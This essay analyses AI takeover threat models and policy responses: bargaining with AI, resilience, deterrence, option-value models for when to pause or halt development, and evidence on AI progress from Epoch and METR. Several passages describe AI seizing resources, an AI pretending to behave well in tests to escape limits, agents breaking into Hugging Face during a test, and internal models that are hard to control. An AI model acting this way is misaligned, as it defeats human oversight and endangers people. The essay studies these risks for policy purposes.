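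Salib and Goldstein's numbers also stay fixed as AI grows stronger, although a stronger AI would be more likely to win a war and human work might be worth less to it. They reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, an AI could be better than humans at every task and still gain by hiring them, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. This shows that an AI can do better by trading with humans than by ignoring them, but not that trade would be better than seizing the land, energy and chips that humans own. In Mohseni's model, an AI's need for humans protects them only until it can produce enough without them.

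Trade could even speed up the power shift, since the AI in the vaccine example receives computing power in return. Salib and Goldstein argue that the incentive for peace is strong enough to outweigh this risk, and that the law could penalise AI systems for making themselves too powerful. But a court can fine an AI only while the AI is too weak to ignore the fine, so this protection weakens as AI becomes more powerful and humans need it more.

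There is evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups was about to become so strong that it no longer needed the other. The evidence therefore gives much stronger support for granting AI systems rights while they still depend on humans than for relying on those rights once they no longer do.

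### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose reducing the danger without making a bargain with AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They complain that many AI executives overlook such obstacles, and that so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down.

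If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI's power grows more slowly than its capability, and humans have time to prepare. They want a wide range of defences, of which aligning the models is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people have detailed plans for building and aligning advanced AI but few for preparing society to adapt to it.

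*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides some evidence that adoption is slow. It found that where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind the invention of new methods. One reason is that systems often do worse in practice than in tests. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

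Resilience avoids much of the commitment problem, because humans who can withstand an attack need to trust the AI less. Stronger defences also improve humans' chances in any later conflict, which makes a deal easier to reach, as slowing the AI would.

Cautious organisations may keep humans from handing power to AI too quickly, but slow adoption is little protection against an AI that takes power or otherwise acts without permission. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without needing it to adopt them first.

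Some organisations are not cautious either. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so each invention causes a shock that lasts until laws and customs catch up. Gabe and Shimi think society can no longer absorb these shocks reliably.

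The main difficulty for the resilience position is that it needs institutions to be slow to adopt AI but quick to defend themselves against it, and often the same institutions must do both. A hospital that takes ten years to approve a new diagnostic tool may also take years to replace its vulnerable computers. Kapoor and colleagues answer that institutions need serious reform, and that finding a bottleneck is only the start. In medicine, they would next ask how to make drug testing faster. They also concede that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and object only when preserving the status quo becomes an end in itself. Their position is therefore compatible with a cap on AI's growth, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

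How much time institutions need depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

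Even if that gap persists, it may not help defenders much. It is usually easy to check whether an attack on a computer has succeeded, so AI may improve quickly at cyberattacks, one of the threats society has to withstand. AI can help defenders find weaknesses too, but people in thousands of organisations then have to fix them.

Governments could at least find out whether their defences are keeping up with AI. Tests of a model before release are a poor guide to the harm it will do, so the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI. If repeated assessments showed defences falling behind, that could be a trigger for slowing AI development.

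### Riding out the transition

RAND's version of resilience is about rivalry between states. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that countries will race to build AGI because they believe the first to succeed will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The same belief could tempt a country that is falling behind to attack.

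Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many choices as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it. It therefore depends much less on a correct forecast than an early halt or a late pause does.

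The case for changing the power shift draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The best-known example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither superpower had to strike first to be safe. A country that could withstand its rival's lead in AI would likewise have less to fear from coming second and would not need to trust its rival's promises.

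Countries can also start changing the power shift without an agreement. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. A country may gain from investing in them even if no other country does, whereas it falls behind if it halts AI development alone. However, if only one of two rivals becomes able to withstand the other's AI, the other's relative power declines, which gives it a new reason to act early. Submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War partly because both superpowers had them.

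The strategy is less convincing against AI itself. Spare data centres and well-protected power supplies would make a country's AI harder for an enemy to disable, but could also make it harder for the country's own government to shut down. Withstanding a disaster also requires humans to remain in control afterwards, and MIRI argues that they would not.

It is also unclear how humans would deter an AI. Nuclear deterrence worked between countries that each had cities to lose, and Goldstein doubts that AI systems would have anything equivalent. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" in advance, which for AI might match each human city with a particular group of computers. That would deter an AI only if it needed those computers and could not copy itself elsewhere first.

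## How uncertain growth, slow detection and lost benefits set the best moment to stop

Anyone who wants to halt, pause or slow AI development has to decide when to begin. A small model can show what the best date depends on. Its numbers are round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates of how fast AI is improving or how late people notice its dangers.

### The last safe date

Suppose the capability of the best AI systems doubles every d months, and they become dangerous at eight times today's level. Eight times is three doublings, so the danger begins in month 3d. Humans cannot stop it at once. They need time to find out what the systems can do (the detection lag) and more time to put an effective limit in force (the response lag). If the two lags together last L months, the last safe moment to begin acting is month

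3d − L.

If L is 8 months and capability doubles every 6 months, the danger begins in month 18, so humans must begin acting by month 10.

Suppose nobody knows d, which is equally likely to be 3 or 9. The last safe moment to act is then month 1 in the fast case and month 19 in the slow one. If humans begin at the average of these dates, month 10, their limit takes effect in month 18. That is nine months before the danger begins in the slow case but nine months after it begins in the fast case, so acting at the average date has an even chance of being too late.

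| Capability doubles every | Danger begins | Last safe moment to begin | Capability at that moment | What a six-month-old test shows when danger begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 9 | month 1 | 1.3 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 6 months | month 18 | month 10 | 3.2 times today's | 4 times today's |
| 9 months | month 27 | month 19 | 4.3 times today's | 5 times today's |

Old measurements make this worse. When the latest reliable test is six months old, actual capability is twice the measured level if it doubles every six months, and four times that level if it doubles every three. In the faster case, a dangerous system would already exist when the official figure was only twice today's level. Faster growth makes the error larger and leaves less time to correct it.

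Delayed measurement also keeps people from knowing which case they are in. By month 3, capability has doubled in the fast case and grown by about a quarter in the slow one. If test results arrive six months late, nobody sees this difference until month 9, when the danger begins in the fast case.

A trigger set at a fixed level of capability only partly solves the problem, because the level at which humans must begin acting depends on how fast capability is growing. To be safe in the fast case, the trigger must go off at 1.3 times today's level. In the slow case, the same trigger would go off in month 3, sixteen months earlier than necessary. A trigger that also accounted for the speed of growth would do better, if humans could measure that speed in time.

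Each month cut from the lags moves the last safe moment a month later in every case. A government willing to act on a forecast, as Anthropic did when it declared its threshold for faster AI progress met, can skip the detection lag. If detection takes six of the eight months, skipping it moves the last safe moment to month 7 in the fast case and month 25 in the slow one.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins matters less than one might expect, because growth is exponential. If the danger begins at 16 times today's level instead of 8, humans gain the time of one doubling, only three months in the fast case. If it begins at 4 times, the last safe moment to act in the fast case was two months ago.

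Economists who study pollution face a similar problem when damage becomes severe at an unknown tipping point. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, warns that policymakers cannot just plan for the expected values. In the AI model, the average doubling time is six months, which would put capability in month 9 at 2.8 times today's level. But capability will actually be either 8 times or 2 times today's level, an average of 5. Planning around the average doubling time therefore underestimates average capability and misses the dangerous case, in which capability grows eightfold.

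### What waiting gains

If stopping early lost no benefits, humans should act by month 1. But if each further month of development brings one month's worth of benefit, waiting from month 1 to month 19 gains 18 months of benefit. Waiting is safe in the slow case, but in the fast case AI systems pass the danger level with no limit in force, and a disaster follows with probability q.

Suppose a disaster costs 1,000 months of benefit, or about 83 years' worth. The fast case has a probability of one half, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × q × 1,000, or 500q. Stopping at month 1 is better if

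500q > 18,

which is true when q is above 3.6%. Someone who thinks that a system past the danger level has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster should therefore stop at month 1, even though half the time this will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Suppose humans could also learn d by pausing for three months at month 1, and would resume work only in the slow case. They would then get 15 of the 18 months of benefit in the slow case and none in the fast case, an average of 7.5. Waiting until month 19 gives 18 − 500q, so pausing is better than waiting when q is above 2.1%. Pausing is also better than halting permanently at month 1, however large q is, because a permanent halt gives up the benefits of the slow case as well.

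The 2.1% is slightly too high because it counts benefits only up to month 19. Capability stands still during the pause, so in the slow case humans could safely continue for three more months. Counting those months would lower the figure to 1.8%.

These results depend heavily on how bad a disaster would be. If it would be ten times as bad, a tenth of the probability is enough to justify stopping.

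| Cost of a disaster | Halting at month 1 beats waiting if q is above | A three-month pause beats waiting if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months of benefit | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 months of benefit | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 months of benefit | 0.36% | 0.21% |

Much of the moral disagreement about AI is about which row to use. People who count future generations would treat extinction as equal to losing far more than 10,000 months of benefit. People who agree with Bostrom that each month of delay means many deaths would value a month of benefit more, so they would equate a disaster with fewer months.

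If the chance of fast growth is 10% instead of 50%, and a disaster again means losing 1,000 months, halting at month 1 beats waiting only when q is above 18%, while pausing beats waiting when q is above 4.5%. A pause therefore has its greatest advantage over a halt when the danger is probably far away, because a halt would then usually be a mistake.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The pause does well because it keeps the choice open until humans know more. Economists call this advantage option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea for irreversible environmental decisions. For example, a valley cannot be made wild again once people build on it, so leaving it wild for another year keeps both choices open.

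Looking back at that work, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. At the start of the second, the owners learn whether the land is worth more wild or built on. If they have kept it wild, they can choose the better use each time. If they had to settle the matter in advance, they could only choose the use that was better on average. Writing W and B for the second-period values of wild and built land, and E for an average over everything that might happen, the option value is

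E[max(W, B)] − max(E[W], E[B]).

This is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing before.

The same formula works for AI. Suppose q is 3% and a disaster is as bad as losing 1,000 months of benefits. Continuing until month 19 is then worth 18 months in the slow case and 18 − 30 = −12 in the fast case, while stopping at month 1 is worth zero in both. Humans who cannot learn d should continue, for an average gain of 3 months. If they could learn d immediately, they would continue only in the slow case, for an average gain of 9. The option value is the difference, 6 months. The three-month pause they need to learn d loses only 1.5 months on average, so it is well worth taking.

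If q is below 1.8%, continuing is better even in the fast case. Learning d would then not change the decision, so the option value is zero.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in 1994. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for 10 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 15 or 5, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth 110 today, so building now makes an expected profit of 10. But an owner who waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises. That plan is worth about 30 today, so waiting is better even though building now is profitable. Fisher shows that this is formally the same option value as in the valley case.

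The valley and factory examples seem to support opposite conclusions about AI. If building a dangerous AI is like building on the valley, humans should wait until they know more. But a halt is also an investment, since it requires a large sacrifice now for an uncertain gain later. If nobody can undo the halt, the factory owner's reasoning supports waiting before imposing it.

### When both mistakes are permanent

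Pindyck found both kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy and says that they "work in opposite directions". Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favours acting early. But a power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which favours waiting until the harm is clearer.

Whether good or bad news matters more depends on which mistake people could correct. If the damage is permanent, they should worry most about bad news, because they can respond to good news by relaxing the rules. Pindyck calls this the bad-news principle. If the spending is permanent, a good-news principle applies, because people will regret the policy if the harm turns out to be small.

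Losing control of AI would be permanent, and a halt might be too, since politicians might not want to take the blame for lifting it. Suppose that in the slow case the three-month pause has a one-in-ten chance of never ending, and that losing AI's benefits for good would also mean a loss of 1,000 months. This adds about 50 months to the expected loss from pausing and raises the value of q above which pausing beats waiting from 2.1% to about 12%. If the chance of getting stuck is one in a hundred, the threshold is about 3%. In this example, making sure a pause can end matters much more than making it a month shorter.

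Extinction is permanent, however, while a halt lasts only as long as each new generation keeps it. Setting both losses at 1,000 months therefore probably exaggerates the harm of a halt, at least for people who care about future generations. But if only people alive today count, as in Bostrom's models, a fifty-year halt is permanent for everyone who dies during it.

*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) finds that when both irreversibilities are present, the best policy depends on an environmental threshold and an economic one. In a related abstract, *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims notes that the economic irreversibility, which includes political inflexibility as well as money already spent, often has the larger effect. This supports the worry that nobody would lift a halt, but the finding concerns environmental damage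 and may not carry over to human extinction.

Option value can also mislead people who say that humans can always stop later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier business research that not every series of decisions contains a real option. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real choice then. Humans who put off a halt have such an option only until month 3d − L, after which they can no longer stop before the danger begins.

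### Whether waiting teaches anything

According to the OECD, option value requires an opportunity to gather new information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumes this information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption is disputed for AI, since people may learn about its dangers mainly by building and using it.

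Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

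A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the least dangerous sectors should go first. In one example, people initially think there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, their estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The new technology should take about 40 years to spread to the whole economy if it grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

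Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a technology more slowly when it brings faster growth. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth raises the possible loss. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. Both reasons apply only if the damage in a sector is greater than what the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

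The result supports caution only about using fast-growing AI. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, and it does no harm until it is used. But AI can do harm before it is adopted, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The damage in the example is only one to five times a sector's output, far less than extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and should be interpreted cautiously.

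Gans (2024) replied directly to their assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which argues that if harms appear only when people use AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner. His model has two periods. Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 3, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, people should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 33%. But if full adoption reveals the harm and they can then withdraw the AI, they should try it whenever that chance is below 49%.

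If they cannot withdraw it, full adoption at the start is best under the same numbers only when the chance of harm is below 21%. When the chance is somewhat higher, it is best to start small and watch what happens.

Gans writes mainly about harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people can observe and partly correct. For those harms, he makes a strong argument against stopping AI long before it reaches the danger level. The argument fails for an irreversible loss of control, because people would discover the danger only when the disaster happened.

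In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it, which nobody can undo, and by waiting, which delays the gains. The company may know more than the regulator and may bear only part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the limit as new evidence arrives. This is also the only such policy that the regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

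In the doubling model, a speed limit could remove the fast case. If capability may double no more than once every nine months, the last safe moment is month 19, however fast developers could have gone. Developers give up the benefits of faster progress, but nobody has to guess d. The regulator still has to notice when a developer breaks the limit, so the detection lag matters.

Waiting may also make AI safer, which a pause that only reveals d does not. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a month's pause is worth when safety researchers use it to reduce later danger. If m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of running the current model for another month, the value of a short pause, per month, is

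mA − w.

Gan takes many of his figures from the AI Futures Project. It estimates that going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance corresponds to a total danger A of about 1.39, on a scale where danger adds up from month to month. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of the 1.39. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little future danger remains for the research to reduce.

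In this scenario, a year's pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting later is no better unless early safety research loses much of its value for later models. If half of that value is lost by the end, and research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to start is around month 9. A pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Bostrom may be right that safety research goes better on more advanced systems, but that may not be a strong reason to wait for them.

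The largest gap in the calculation is m, the amount of danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan uses the figure that fits the AI Futures Project's guess about what regulation could achieve. If the true value is below 57% of that figure, no policy can both keep the risk to about 1.6% per company each month and delay AI by no more than a year.

### Acting on imperfect signals

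In the doubling model, capability grows steadily at an unknown rate, but a developer could also cross a limit in secret. Debs and Monteiro (2014) study the same problem between states in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to invest in arms, whereas the usual theory of preventive war is about economic growth. If a rival can see that decision, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and there is no war. Otherwise, a state may be tempted to build the weapon secretly and reveal it once it is too late to stop. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence and hit a state that was building nothing, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

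Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is secretly training a dangerous system. An inspection would catch 80% of violators, but would also falsely flag 20% of innocent developers. If the system exists and nobody stops it, it will certainly cause a disaster that destroys 1,000 months of benefit. Forcing the developer to stop loses 18 months of benefit. The government should therefore act whenever the chance of a violation is above 1.8%.

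After an alarm, the chance that the developer has broken the limit is 31%. After a clean inspection it is still 2.7%, which is high enough that the government should stop the developer, even though it will be wrong in 97% of such cases. The developer then has less reason to obey the limit, because obeying won't prevent it from being stopped. If the inspection caught 95% of violators, the chance of a violation after a clean result would be only 0.7%, and the government could let the developer continue. Honest developers therefore have a strong interest in being easy to inspect.

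The example also shows that mistakes become more common when stopping the developer means giving up less benefit. If a halt meant losing 50 months of benefit instead of 18, the government would need at least a 5% chance of guilt to act, and even the weaker inspection would be enough to clear an innocent developer. A halt that needs only an order has many advantages, but governments will be tempted to use it on weaker evidence than they would need for a war.

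Measures short of a halt can make signs of friendly aims more reliable. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state unsure whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state adopts limited containment instead of full trust, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of friendly aims, good enough in the model to avert a preventive war even when the power shift is large. Limits on what an AI system may do could work similarly by reducing what it would gain from good behaviour in tests. But the model is about states, and an AI that expected the limits to end later would still have a reason to pretend.

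### When to wait for evidence

Waiting for evidence is right if the evidence can arrive in time to act on it. With an eight-month lag and a real chance that capability doubles every three months, there is almost no time for that. If humans cut the lag to three months and keep their measurements up to date, the last safe moment in the fast case is month 6. By month 3, they could tell the fast case from the slow one and still have three months left to act, so they would not need to pause development to find out.

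The evidence also has to be able to change the decision. A government gains nothing by waiting for test results if it would continue or halt regardless of what they show. And the evidence has to come from something people can survive, such as tests, small failures or use in areas where they can withdraw the AI.

Waiting is easier to defend when the likely harm is reversible or when a halt would probably outlast the reasons for it. If a pause would reliably end, humans can stop first and collect the evidence during the pause, which weakens the case for waiting. Stopping first is then the better choice whenever the capability could plausibly grow fast enough to leave no time to act once the evidence arrived, unless a disaster is so unlikely, or would do so little harm, that the months of lost benefits matter more.

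## What is known about the speed of AI progress and the delay in noticing danger

Several organisations measure how fast AI is improving. The evidence on how long people take to notice a danger and respond comes from a handful of cases, mostly from 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 tests, or benchmarks, into one score for each model. Epoch AI, a research group, built it to follow progress over longer periods than a single benchmark allows. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, at 150, and that only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

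Between 2023 and early 2025, the best score among conventional models rose by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Had the earlier trend continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144, but the leading model scored 162. A single change in method more than doubled the pace, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume today's pace will last.

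The newest results are above even the faster line. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, and about a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch's line gives about 168 for that week, so the two models arrived about five months early. They may still fit that trend, but only barely, since Epoch expects nine in ten new leading models to score within a range that ran from about 164 to 174 in mid-November. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index to add models and benchmarks. A few more releases should show whether the pace has changed again.

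A model can score high on the index and still fall short at real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of staff. The index also describes one model at a time and leaves out how many copies people can run, though in a conflict the number of copies would matter as well as their skill. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

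The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes about half the time. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or tenfold growth a year. These figures are close to the middle and fast cases in the doubling model, but nobody knows how many doublings separate today's systems from dangerous ones.

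Time horizons are also becoming harder to estimate. A model that can do a week's work needs longer test tasks than one that can do an hour's, and evaluators have to know how long people take to do those tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who tested only public models, report that capabilities are improving rapidly and that the improvement is getting harder to measure.

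### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's unpublished records, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

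Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the investigators dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let them include models that Anthropic never released. They relied on Anthropic's records and interviews, and did not ask to test the unreleased models themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

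The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

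Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its acceleration an illusion. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading.

The speed-up is much easier to see inside the company than outside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the pace did not change lastingly. That argument is hard to defend when the internal models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

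Readers cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published evidence alone supports some acceleration, perhaps a slight one, so believing in a doubling depends partly on trusting METR's judgement.

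### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The cause of the acceleration matters because extra staff speed up research only as fast as a company can hire, whereas better AI can help build even better AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but this guess is very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure either.

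Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and training runs are still growing at their old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

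Developing better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so doubling progress takes four times the work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore arrives at a rough figure of ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

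Her figure is close to one from Anthropic's employees, who said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people felt faster than they were.

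Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output, although others at METR disagree. A tenfold speed-up is possible on this evidence, but that estimate depends on a series of assumptions and a poll.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted material that included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Much of the visible evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Deciding which experiments are worth running may remain slow even after AI speeds up the experiments themselves.

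### Current forecasts

The shortest forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

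Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The two forecasts are compatible because a weaker kind of AGI could arrive first.

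Ord's median date of 2038 is for a different event, the arrival of an AI that could take over the world. That event matters most for window theory and is the hardest to date from test scores. An AI might automate research and still depend on humans for electricity and chips, or become dangerous through cyberattacks before it can do a scientist's job.

Recent experience suggests that the faster forecasts shouldn't be treated as fringe views. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In the spring, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, which implies a smaller speedup in overall progress. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration either. These observers were well informed and their error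 appeared within months, though one surprise does not prove that people always underestimate AI.

### From a new capability to public knowledge

The detection lag is the time it takes for someone to measure a new capability and then for people outside the company to learn of it. The response lag is the time needed to make a decision and carry it out.

Anthropic's acceleration is the best-documented example. METR estimates that it began around October 2025. Anthropic discussed the risks of automated research in a February 2026 report, but in May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, a newer model, so it was already behind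 the company's work (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

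In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned this sixteen weeks after July 15. Measurement problems explain only part of the delay, because Anthropic had most of the relevant figures by August. The delay arose largely because the company chose what to publish, and because a rule with a fixed threshold makes the difference between 1.97 and 2 seem important.

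The gap between what companies have and what the public knows may be widening. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

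Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but outsiders who judge progress by public releases would see almost none of it. A government review that begins when a company applies to release a model would not happen. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

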